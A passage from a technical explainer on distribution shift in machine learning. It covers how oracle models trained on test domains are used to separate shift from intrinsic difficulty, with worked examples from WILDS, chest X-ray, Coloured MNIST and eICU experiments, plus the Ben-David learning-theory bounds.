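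Koh and colleagues conclude from the mixed-to-test results that low scores on the test domains do not come from those domains being intrinsically harder. The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the choice of training data accounts for part of the loss. To establish that the domains are equally difficult, a researcher would also need the second bracket of the identity, which compares two models scored on different domains.

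### When the scoring data also change

For iWildCam, Camelyon17 and Py150, the main comparison is train-to-train, so the gap in the table is the whole left-hand side of the identity, including any difference in difficulty.

Random assignment of cameras in iWildCam and repositories in Py150 should keep that difference small, so the 16-point drop for iWildCam is probably due mostly to the shift.

The Camelyon17 drop of 22.9 points is harder to interpret because the dataset has only five hospitals. If difficulty explained the entire drop, a model trained on the test hospital's slides would score only about 70%. That seems unlikely, since the same kind of model scores 93% elsewhere, but the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the test hospital. The shift could account for almost all of the drop or considerably less. If the test hospital's slides are easier than the other hospitals',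 it could account for more than 22.9 points.

### A disparity that the shift did not cause

Koh and colleagues also report a case in which the check ruled out the shift as an explanation. They used records of pedestrian stops under the New York police's "stop-and-frisk" policy to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations.

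Training models specifically on the groups and locations with the worst performance did not shrink the disparities. This tested the natural guess that a model trained on everyone had learned patterns that did not hold for some groups. The specially trained models are in effect test-only oracles. In the terms of the identity, A(test, test) was no better than A(train, test), so the oracle gap was about zero and the disparity came entirely from the difficulty of the test domain.

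Black and Hispanic pedestrians, for whom the models performed worst, made up more than 90% of the stops, so these groups were not too small to learn from. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data are noisier for some groups and locations, possibly because of biased policing. Among people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, Black people were five times less likely to have one than White people, so officers may have been stopping them on weaker grounds. The records of those stops would then contain less information about who had a weapon. The oracle result does not prove that noisier data caused the poor performance, since a missing input or an unsuitable type of model could also limit the accuracy of both models.

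These experiments suggest that collecting more data of the same kind from the worst-performing groups would not help, though someone who saw only the disparity might recommend it. (Koh and colleagues oppose the policy itself, and any version of it that relies on machine learning.) The gap also disappears in the eICU intensive-care records that Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues studied alongside their chest X-rays.

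### Choosing datasets by their gap

A performance drop was one of three conditions for including a dataset in *WILDS*. The other two were a realistic application and "potential leverage", meaning that the training data had to cover several domains and include metadata from which a method could learn to generalise. Koh and colleagues looked for shifts that were hard for standard models but not hopeless.

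They left out five cases in which a realistic shift caused no appreciable drop:

- weapon possession in the stop-and-frisk data, across racial groups and locations
- the binding of regulatory proteins to DNA, across cell types
- object recognition for autonomous driving, across locations
- the sentiment of Amazon reviews, across product categories and over time
- the sentiment of Yelp reviews, across users and over time

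The benchmark nevertheless includes Amazon reviews, with users as the domains. The same data source can therefore pass or fail depending on how the designers divide it.

Selecting datasets this way makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare methods, because a method can only recover performance that was lost. But it makes the gaps in the ten *WILDS* datasets a poor guide to how often real shifts cause harm, because estimating that frequency requires counting the excluded cases too. Where the selection relied on a train-to-train comparison, a dataset could also have qualified partly because its test domain was harder.

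### What kind of shift caused the gap

A researcher cannot tell from the size of the oracle gap what kind of shift produced it. A new hospital may treat older patients, which changes the inputs. It may also apply a stricter definition of pneumonia, which changes the label given to the same image. Zhang and colleagues estimate these two kinds of shift, covariate shift and concept shift, separately for NICO++, but their estimates describe the dataset, not how much each kind of shift lowers a particular model's performance.

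Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to measure that cost. Take a fixed model, and let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. For an input x, let R_P(x) be the model's expected loss when labels follow P, and R_Q(x) its expected loss when they follow Q. These two functions can only be compared at inputs that occur in both distributions. The method therefore uses a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p and q are the densities of the inputs under P and Q, the density of S is proportional to pq/(p + q). The increase in the model's loss from P to Q is then the sum of three terms:

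E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)] (change of inputs, from P to S)

\+ E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)] (change of label given the input)

\+ E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)] (change of inputs, from S to Q).

The P-to-S term is large when the test domain has more of the inputs that were already hard for the model in training. The middle term compares the model's losses on the same mix of inputs under the two sets of labels. The S-to-Q term is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms is partly arbitrary, and in practice it often makes sense to think of them together.

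Nobody can collect data from S, so Cai and colleagues reweight the data they have. They train a second classifier to predict which distribution an input came from, and give the most weight to the examples it classifies least confidently. This method needs labelled test-domain data to evaluate the original model, but less than training an oracle would require.

Their main example uses US census data to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained on West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The decomposition attributed much of the loss to a change in how the label depends on the input. The authors had created this change by leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so two people with identical records could have different chances of having a job in the two states. When the authors added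 education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The example shows that the method can detect a cause its authors already knew about, but it is weaker evidence that an analyst would think of the right missing variable in an unfamiliar problem.

In two further experiments, Cai and colleagues changed the ages of the people in the training data. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population, and the decomposition attributed the loss of accuracy mainly to inputs that were rare in training. This model needed new data, and training on more people of all ages raised its accuracy to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, accuracy started at a similar 69%, and reweighting the existing training data was enough to raise it to 80%.

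The same analysis helps to explain why a specialised method can fail. Cai and colleagues applied it to FMoW, using a network's learned features instead of the raw images. They compared ERM with DANN, the gradient-reversal method of Ganin and Lempitsky, which trains a network to produce features that are hard to tell apart between domains. DANN lost less accuracy than ERM to changes in the features but much more to changes in the relation between features and labels, and it did no better than ERM in the test domain.

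This decomposition differs from the division into shift and difficulty. If labels are noisier in the test domain for the same inputs, Cai and colleagues' method would attribute the extra errors to a change in the distribution of labels given the input, which is a kind of shift. An oracle trained on the test domain would make those errors too, so the identity would count them as difficulty.

The two analyses are therefore more informative together. A large label-given-input term with a large oracle gap suggests that the test domain follows a different rule, which a model could learn from test-domain labels. If the term is large but the oracle gap is near zero, that suggests noisy labels or a missing input, as long as the oracle had enough training data. Collecting more labels of the same kind would then probably not help.

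### A gap does not show reliance on spurious cues

A shift can lower a model's performance whether or not the model relied on domain-specific cues. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes these two cases for classifiers that detect fake speech. A change in recording conditions degrades almost any model, even one that learned the right features. A shortcut is a regularity of the training corpus that a model used in place of those features, and it harms only the models that used it. An oracle trained on the new recordings could do better in either case, so a large oracle gap does not show that the model used a shortcut.

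In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use this to criticise the benchmarks themselves. They start from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which, among models trained on the same domains, those with higher accuracy on held-out data from those domains usually also have higher accuracy on the test domain.

One would not expect this if relying on a cue lowered accuracy in the test domain. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), in which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes the research, gives the example of a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube gains accuracy on similar data but could miss the condition in patients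 who have not yet been treated. If the test domain consisted of such patients, the models that relied most on the tube would tend to score higher in training and lower in testing.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and find that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They therefore call a benchmark that shows accuracy on the line "misspecified" for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They audited leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and *WILDS*, and found that most are misspecified in this way.

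A benchmark can have this problem and a large oracle gap at once. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% in the training domains and 60%, 66% and 72% in the test domain, where an oracle scores 85%. Every model is at least 13 points below the oracle, but the best model in the training domains is also the best in the test domain. Whatever raised accuracy in the training domains seems to have helped, or at least not hurt, in the test domain, so a method designed to ignore unstable cues has little to gain. This could also explain why ERM was so hard to beat in DomainBed, since most of the datasets may not have had the problem that the specialised methods were designed to solve.

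The oracle gap is still meaningful under this argument, since the shift lowers those models' accuracy. But narrowing the gap on such a benchmark does not show that a method ignores spurious cues. To test for that, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend datasets without accuracy on the line, and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new ones.

A follow-up by a largely different group, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), complicates the claim that the benchmarks lack harmful cues. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of the test examples, of a given size, on which the pattern reverses and models with higher training-domain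 accuracy do worse. They chose the subsets using some of the models and checked them on others.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with a reversed pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects from four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
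| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (animals) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in four styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

*Subsets on which the correlation between training-domain and test-domain accuracy falls to about −0.3 or below. The shares follow from the two counts.*

The correlation between training-domain and test-domain accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. In Terra Incognita, the excluded photographs tended to resemble the training data, for example by showing a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight, while the selected ones included partly hidden animals and infrared shots. These test sets may therefore contain many examples on which unstable cues do harm, even though the harm is not visible in the average over all examples.

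A search for reversed patterns will tend to find some, so the controls matter. Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, which suggests difficulty alone does not reverse the pattern. These controls do not fully exclude labelling errors, since a better model is more likely to predict the true class of a mislabelled image and so be marked wrong. Such errors could plausibly explain a subset of 6%, but hardly one of 77%.

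An oracle could help to explain why the best transferred models do badly on the selected examples. If the oracle classifies them well, random labelling errors and intrinsic difficulty are unlikely to be the reason. If it also does badly, the subset is probably hard or mislabelled, and its reversed pattern is weak evidence of a spurious cue.

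## What training on all domains together tests

If an oracle correctly classifies images that every transferred model gets wrong, then some model can classify them. An all-domain oracle can show more, because it must also fit the training domains. Koh and colleagues therefore treat mixed-to-test training as a check on whether a shift is tractable for a model family (the set of functions that an architecture can represent). If the oracle succeeds, the family contains a model that can handle the test domain, so the transferred model's low score must come from its training.

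A mixed-to-test score covers only the test domain. A model could score well there and still do badly in the training domains, so the researcher should also score the oracle on held-out data from the training domains. High scores in all the domains prove that one model can do well in all of them, but low scores don't prove that no model can, because they may only reflect poor hyperparameters or too few labels from the test domain.

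### The Ben-David bound and λ

Learning theory has a counterpart to this check. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one domain, the source, will work in another, the target. The source corresponds to the training domains and the target to the test domain. They consider tasks with two possible labels and a model family H. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of a model h in the source and the target, then

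λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

is the smallest sum of the two errors that any single model in the family attains. For every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the family can behave on the two sets of inputs. Any two models in H disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these shares over all pairs of models. Estimating it requires no labels. (With finite samples the bound has a further term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.)

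To prove the bound, let h\* be the model that attains λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most ½ d(S, T). In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Adding these terms gives the bound, since ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*) is λ.

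Estimating λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of them would have no need to adapt a model from elsewhere. In their own experiments on Amazon reviews they treated λ as negligible, because positive and negative words mean much the same whatever the product. Benchmark researchers do have the labels, and an all-domain oracle ĥ gives them an upper limit. Since ĥ belongs to H and λ is a minimum over H,

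λ ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + ε_T(ĥ).

An oracle with an error rate of 6% in the training domains and 9% in the test domain shows that λ is at most 0.15, apart from sampling error in the two rates. A researcher can get the tightest limit by giving the training domains and the test domain equal total weight in training. If the test domain makes up a share β of the pool, ERM's objective is in effect (1 − β)ε_S + βε_T, which is proportional to ε_S + ε_T only when β is one half.

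The bound rarely gives a useful number. In the review experiments, the estimated distance from books or DVDs to clothing was well above one half, so the bound did not guarantee better accuracy than guessing. The appendix to *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* compares about 40 measures as predictors of a model's test-domain error. The rank correlation with test-domain error was 0.71 for training-domain error but only about 0.05 for the basic divergence estimates. The bound is more useful for separating the possible reasons for failure than for predicting an error rate.

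### A good model may exist without being findable

A small λ means that some model does well in both domains, but data from the training domains may not be enough to find it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that λ can be arbitrarily small while every learning algorithm without target labels risks an error rate of at least one half. This holds even if the algorithm has unlabelled target inputs and the same labelling rule applies in both domains.

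In a numerical example of their construction, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and H contains threshold rules, which label everything below a cut-off positive and everything else negative. Source inputs are spread evenly over the whole range and are positive up to 0.85, negative from 0.85 to 0.95, and positive above 0.95. Target inputs all lie above 0.95, alternating with the source inputs there, and their labels are either all positive or all negative.

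If the target labels are positive, a cut-off at 1 makes no errors in the target and errs on 10% of the source. If they are negative, a cut-off at 0.85 makes no errors in the target and errs on 5% of the source. So λ is at most 0.10 in both cases. But the source data and the unlabelled target inputs are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can distinguish them. Any classifier's target error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more. An oracle would need only a few target labels to find the right cut-off.

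This is a worst case with a single source domain, and more training domains can help. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that some model in H has an acceptable error rate in every domain, and ask how many randomly sampled domains a learner must see to find a model that works in nearly all of them. The answer depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some model in H does well on every domain in one group and badly on every domain in the other. A model's success in some domains of such a set is therefore no evidence that it will succeed in the rest.

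Dwork and colleagues prove that this dimension is finite whenever the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of its complexity, is finite. With enough domains, a learner can therefore find a suitable model by minimising the error in the worst training domain. But many benchmarks have only about three training domains, chosen by hand, so the guarantee is of little help there.

### When the input reveals its domain

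The main objection to the single-model test is that one model can contain a separate rule for each domain. Suppose every hospital's X-rays carry a recognisable mark, such as the lettering its scanner adds. A flexible network trained on pooled data can learn to identify the hospital from its mark and apply that hospital's rule for predicting labels. It then has a low error rate at every hospital, even if the hospitals' rules contradict each other. But it needs labels from the test hospital to learn that hospital's rule, and a transferred model is trained without them.

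In an extreme constructed example, hospital A is the training domain and hospital B is the test domain. Each image contains a finding x, which is present (1) or absent (0) equally often, and a mark z, which is 0 at A and 1 at B. The label is x at A and 1 − x at B. A flexible model trained on both hospitals learns to return x when z is 0 and 1 − x when z is 1, and makes no errors. A model trained only on A learns to return x and gets every case at B wrong. The oracle gap is 100 points and λ is zero, but the two hospitals share no rule for reading the finding.

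| Model family | Best accuracy on an equal mix | λ | ½ d | Bound on error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of the finding alone | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear classifiers using the finding and the mark | 75% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Any function of the finding and the mark | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*The constructed example under three model families. The bound is for a model that makes no errors at A.*

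The pooled score ranges from guessing to perfect depending on the model family, although the hospitals stay the same. In the most flexible family, λ is zero only because the models can use the mark. This also makes the divergence as large as possible, because two such models can agree on every image from A and disagree on every image from B. The bound then permits an error rate of 1 at hospital B, which is the error rate the model trained on A has there. The theory therefore accounts for domain recognition through the divergence, but a researcher who looks only at λ or the pooled score will miss it.

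A neural network can identify which hospital a real X-ray came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained one to do this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. It was right for 99.95% of test images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

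A pneumonia network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the combined set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Knowing which hospital an image came from does not help to rank patients within that hospital. This is a good reason to score an all-domain oracle on each domain separately, although an oracle that scores well this way may still rely on rules specific to each hospital.

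To check that the network was exploiting prevalence, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of two hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network had a higher AUROC on new images from those two hospitals than when prevalence was equal. AUROC did not improve on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

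This makes OracleMerged weaker evidence of a shared rule. Zhang and colleagues warn about spurious correlations only for their test-only oracle, but if OracleMerged can recognise PadChest images, it could also learn rules that hold only in that dataset.

### Checking for domain recognition

A researcher can first test whether the domain is recognisable from the trained network's features. Following *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, the researcher takes equal numbers of inputs from the training and test domains, computes their features and labels each input with its domain. The researcher then trains a new classifier on part of this data to predict the domain from the features, and measures its accuracy a on the rest. By a result of Ben-David and colleagues, 2(2a − 1) estimates a simpler form of the divergence. The estimate is 0 when the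 classifier's accuracy is at chance and 2 when it is always right.

Whether the domain can be predicted from a network's features may depend on which layer they come from. In the constructed example, a network could combine the finding and the mark in its early layers and pass only the predicted label to its last layer. The last layer's features would then look the same for both hospitals, even though the network had used the mark. The researcher should therefore also try to predict the domain from earlier layers or from the input itself.

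The oracle may not be using the domain even if the domain is easy to predict. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (*When More is Less*, 2023) trained disease classifiers on the same four X-ray collections as Zhang and colleagues. The networks' features often separated hospitals perfectly, including hospitals absent from the training data, for which the networks could not have learned a local rule.

Compton and colleagues therefore looked for signs that a network was using a patient's hospital to predict disease. If disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, the shortcut "diseased if from A" is right for diseased patients at A and healthy patients at B, and wrong for the other two groups. A network that starts to use this shortcut should improve on the first two groups and get worse on the others. In 47 of 108 settings, adding a second hospital's data lowered the accuracy on the worst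 of the four groups. The pattern expected from the shortcut appeared in 37 of those 47. A network can also use the shortcut without a fall in worst-group accuracy, if the extra data help enough in other ways.

The most direct way to check whether an oracle has learned a shared rule is to train it on the training and test domains and score it on a further domain, where a shared rule should still work but a collection of local rules might not. The network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.815 on images from Indiana, which is no lower than its scores of 0.805 and 0.733 within single hospitals. Those scores are a fairer comparison than its 0.931 on the two hospitals' images combined. The network therefore seems to have learned something about pneumonia that holds in all three places, though Indiana had only 39 cases and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

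*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for a model that predicts the outcomes of language-model agents' attempts at tasks. The domains are the benchmarks that supply the tasks. Training on all the benchmarks together worked as well as training on each one separately. On benchmarks outside the pool, however, AUROC fell to or below that of an untrained encoder, and enlarging the pool did not help. One network could evidently fit every benchmark in the pool without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. Poor results on a new domain can have other causes, and an oracle trained on that domain would show whether it is harder.

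### The test domain's share of the pool

ERM weights each domain by its number of examples, and this alone can determine an all-domain oracle's score. In the constructed example, a model that cannot detect the mark learns the rule of whichever hospital supplies more images. Its accuracy at B is 0% when B supplies less than half of the images and 100% when B supplies more than half, even though the hospitals, labels and model family stay the same. Real domains seldom contradict each other so completely, but whenever fitting one domain better means fitting another worse, the test-domain score depends on the test domain's share of the training data.

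Ben-David and colleagues analyse this by separating the test domain's share β from the weight α that its average error receives in training. Ordinary pooling sets α equal to β. Apart from constants, their bound on how far the trained model's target error exceeds that of the best model for the target is

2B√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) + 2(1 − α)A.

B reflects sampling error and is roughly √(V/m) for a family with VC dimension V and a pool of m examples. A is the mismatch between the domains, essentially ½ d + λ. The sampling term is smallest under ordinary pooling, which weights every example equally. The mismatch term vanishes when α is 1, which means training on the test domain alone. Pooling therefore reduces sampling error but biases the model towards the other domains.

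Once the test domain has at least V/A² labelled examples, the bound is lowest at α = 1, which means training on the test domain alone. Using data from other domains would then loosen the bound, however much data there was. With values chosen to resemble the Amazon reviews (V = 1,601 and A = 0.715), the threshold is about 3,130 examples. In the experiments, too, training on the test domain alone was best once it had enough labels. The threshold is only a rough guide, because it comes from minimising an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself.

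An all-domain oracle can be less accurate on the test domain than a model trained on that domain alone. The linear classifiers in the constructed example are an extreme case. They make no errors on B when trained only on B, but when the training pool comes mostly from A, they fit A perfectly and get half of B's cases wrong, because no linear classifier is right for all four combinations of finding and mark.

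Pooling can also introduce a cue that neither domain has alone. A mark that identifies the hospital does not predict disease within that hospital, but it does in a pool of hospitals with different disease rates. Compton and colleagues found that adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of settings, and in 51% when they kept the training set the same size. These figures cover both hospitals, so they do not show how often accuracy fell at the added one.

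The loss from pooling can be small when the network is large and each hospital supplies tens of thousands of images. In the pneumonia study, the network trained on both collections scored 0.733 on NIH images, compared with 0.750 for one trained on NIH images alone, and the confidence intervals overlap. On Mount Sinai images, the network trained on both scored 0.805, compared with 0.802 for one trained on Mount Sinai images alone.

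## When the baseline is higher than any transferred model could reach

To measure how much of a test-only oracle's score comes from cues that hold only in the test domain, a researcher needs to know how well a model could do with the stable features alone. Nobody knows this for most benchmarks, but in a few datasets researchers inserted the domain-specific cue themselves, so they can train a model without it. That model's score shows how much of the oracle gap a method could close by learning to ignore the cue.

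### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced both IRM and the two-class version of Coloured MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25, so even a model that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

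Since the colour depends only on the final label, shape and colour are independent pieces of evidence once the label is fixed, and their log-odds add up. Let s be +1 if the shape suggests label 1 and −1 if it suggests label 0, let c do the same for colour, and let q be the probability that colour agrees with the label. If the two labels are equally common, then

log [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)] = s · log(0.75 / 0.25) + c · log(q / (1 − q)).

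The shape term always has magnitude 1.10, and the best prediction follows whichever term is larger in magnitude. In the two training domains combined, q is 0.85, which gives colour a weight of 1.73, so a model that fits them well follows colour. In the test domain, colour's weight is −2.20, so the best rule is to predict the opposite of the label that colour is associated with in training.

| Shape suggests | Colour suggests | Share of test images | Log-odds from the training domains | Log-odds from the test domain |
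|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% | +2.83 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 35% | −0.64 | +3.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 35% | +0.64 | −3.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 15% | −2.83 | +1.10 |

*Calculated log-odds of label 1. A positive value means that the best prediction is 1.*

The signs are opposite in every row, so an ideal transferred model trained with ERM and an ideal test-only oracle disagree on every image. On the test domain, the transferred model scores 10%, the oracle scores 90%, and a model that uses only shape scores 75%.

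A model that scores at least 75% in the training domain with 90% agreement (q = 0.9) can score at most 75% in the test domain (q = 0.1). The accuracy of any fixed rule is a linear function of q, so its accuracy at q = 0.5 is the average of its accuracies at 0.1 and 0.9. Colour carries no information at q = 0.5, so no rule can exceed 75% there, and that average is therefore at most 75%. Some rules score 90% in the test domain, but they score at most 60% in that training domain, and nothing in the training data would lead a method to choose one.

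*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) trained all the relevant models on this dataset, and its results are close to the calculation.

| Model | Ideal score | Arjovsky and colleagues | Eastwood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training domains | 10 | 17.1 | 27.9 |
| IRM, training domains | 75 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| ERM, greyscale images | 75 | 73.0 | 72.1 |
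| ERM, test domain | 90 | not reported | 89.9 |

*Accuracy in per cent on the Coloured MNIST test domain, averaged over ten runs. The ideal score for IRM assumes that it learns to ignore colour completely.*

The greyscale model is the reference for a model that ignores colour. Its accuracy probably falls short of 75% because it misclassifies some digits, while ERM stays above 10% because a trained network does not follow colour on every image. In Eastwood and colleagues' results, the test-only oracle scores 62.0 points above ERM. The greyscale model achieves 44.2 of those points without colour, and achieving the other 17.8 requires using the test domain's own colour rule.

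Two papers use the word "oracle" for different models on this dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues use it for the greyscale model, and in their table IRM is only 6.1 points below it. Eastwood and colleagues use it for the model trained on the test domain, and IRM is 20.2 points below that. A reader who compared the two papers without checking the definitions might conclude that IRM had become much worse.

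Li and colleagues describe 75% as the "information-theoretic best accuracy" on Coloured MNIST. This is correct for a classifier that must work however colour relates to the label, but a model trained on the test domain can exceed it. Their own method reaches 69.7% in the reversed domain, which is about 5 points below the 75% achievable from shape alone and about 20 points below an ideal oracle trained only on the test domain. The 5-point gap is the better guide to how much a domain generalisation method could still gain.

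The oracle's advantage depends on how strong the cue is in the test domain. The oracle's ideal accuracy is the largest of 0.75, q and 1 − q. If colour agreed with the label 40% of the time, the best rule would follow shape, and the test-only oracle would score 75%, the same as the cue-ignoring reference. Training on the test domain therefore inflates accuracy here only when the local cue predicts the label better than the stable feature does. For measures that depend on more than the predicted class, such as AUROC, a weaker cue can help too, because it still changes how confident the model should be in each prediction.

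### Adding the test domain to the training pool

An all-domain oracle trains on a mixture. Suppose the test domain makes up a share w of the pool and the two training domains divide the rest equally. The average agreement between colour and label is then

q̄ = 0.85(1 − w) + 0.10w = 0.85 − 0.75w.

Coloured MNIST images have no separate mark identifying their domain, so a network cannot apply a different colour rule to each domain, as it could with recognisable hospitals. The best pooled classifier uses the same formula as before, with q̄ in place of q. It follows colour when q̄ is above 0.75 (w below about 0.13), follows shape when q̄ is between 0.75 and 0.25 (w between about 0.13 and 0.8), and reverses the colour rule when q̄ is below 0.25 (w above 0.8).

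| Test domain's share of the pool | Average colour agreement | Weight of colour | Best pooled rule | Test-domain accuracy | Training-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | +1.73 | Follow colour | 10% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 0.775 | +1.24 | Follow colour | 10% | 85% |
| One third | 0.60 | +0.41 | Follow shape | 75% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | −0.10 | Follow shape | 75% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.175 | −1.55 | Reverse colour | 90% | 15% |
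| 1 | 0.10 | −2.20 | Reverse colour | 90% | 15% |

*Calculated from the rates at which colour agrees with the label. The weight of shape is 1.10 throughout.*

With three domains of equal size, the all-domain oracle happens to score the same as the cue-ignoring reference. But if a researcher replaced only a tenth of the training data with test-domain images, the oracle would score 10%, the same as ERM, and the researcher might report that the shift had no effect. Heavily oversampling the test domain would instead give a score of 90%. A real network's accuracy should change more gradually with the training mix than the table suggests, but the three levels are far enough apart that the mix could determine which conclusion a paper reaches.

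Testing the oracle on the training domains as well can reveal an inflated score, even without a model that ignores the cue, as the last column shows. If the oracle does well in the test domain but far worse than chance in the training domains, as in the bottom two rows, it has learned a rule that the training domains contradict. Its score therefore cannot be a target for a method that learns from those domains.

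### A corrupted label in intensive-care records

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on medical records, with a cue they could switch on and off. The eICU data cover 30,680 patients in American intensive-care units, and the task is to predict from the first 48 hours whether a patient will die in hospital. The training domains are the Midwest, the West and the Northeast, and the test domain is the South. On the unaltered records, ERM scores an AUROC of 0.871 or 0.879 in the South, depending on how the model is selected.

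In an experiment they call CorrLabel, they then gave the network one more input, a copy of the label flipped with a probability that depended on the region. The flip rate was 0.9 in the South. In the three training regions, the rates were 0.1 apart, with a mean of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, so at a mean of 0.1 one region had a perfect copy of the label. Since the rest of the record is unchanged, the ERM model trained without the extra input serves as a reference for a model that ignores this cue. Its AUROC is about 0.87 to 0.88.

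The test-only oracle scored 0.963, about 0.09 above the reference, although the added input contains no medical information. The oracle gains because it can learn to reverse a label that is wrong 90% of the time, which makes that label as useful as one that is right 90% of the time.

A rough calculation shows that the cue is enough to explain the score. On the unaltered records, the test-only oracle had an AUROC of 0.852. Suppose its risk scores, in log-odds, are normally distributed with equal spread for patients who died and patients who survived, and the corrupted label is independent evidence. Adding the reversed label should then raise the AUROC to 0.964, almost exactly the measured value. Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they describe this oracle as completely reliant on the spurious correlation. The corrupted label alone would give an AUROC of only 0.90, so the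 oracle must also be using the clinical data.

The same calculation explains most of the variation in the other models. In a pool that includes the South, the relevant flip rate is the average. Weighted by region size (10,985 patients in the Midwest, 4,527 in the West, 2,495 in the Northeast and 10,827 in the South), the averages are about 0.37, 0.50 and 0.62.

| Mean flip rate over the three training regions | Average flip rate in the pool | All-domain oracle, calculated | All-domain oracle, measured | ERM, calculated | ERM, measured |
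|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.767 | 0.25 | 0.305 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.862 | 0.65 | 0.694 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.911 | 0.85 | 0.865 |

*AUROC in the South. The measured values are those of Zhang and colleagues, with models selected on the training domains. The averages and calculated values are arithmetic from the region sizes, flip rates and scores on unaltered records.*

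The paper does not specify which training region had which flip rate, so these averages assume that the rates follow the order in which it lists the regions. The reverse order would raise the pool averages by about 0.06 and fit the measured scores less well.

When the average is 0.37, the corrupted label is right more often than wrong in the pool, so the all-domain oracle learns to rely on it, which lowers its score in the South to 0.767. At 0.50, the label carries almost no information on average, and the oracle scores 0.862, close to the cue-ignoring reference. At 0.62, the label is wrong more often than right, so the oracle learns to reverse it and scores 0.911, above the reference. Only the data from the other regions changed between these cases, yet a researcher who read the all-domain oracle as an upper bound would have set a different limit for the South each time.

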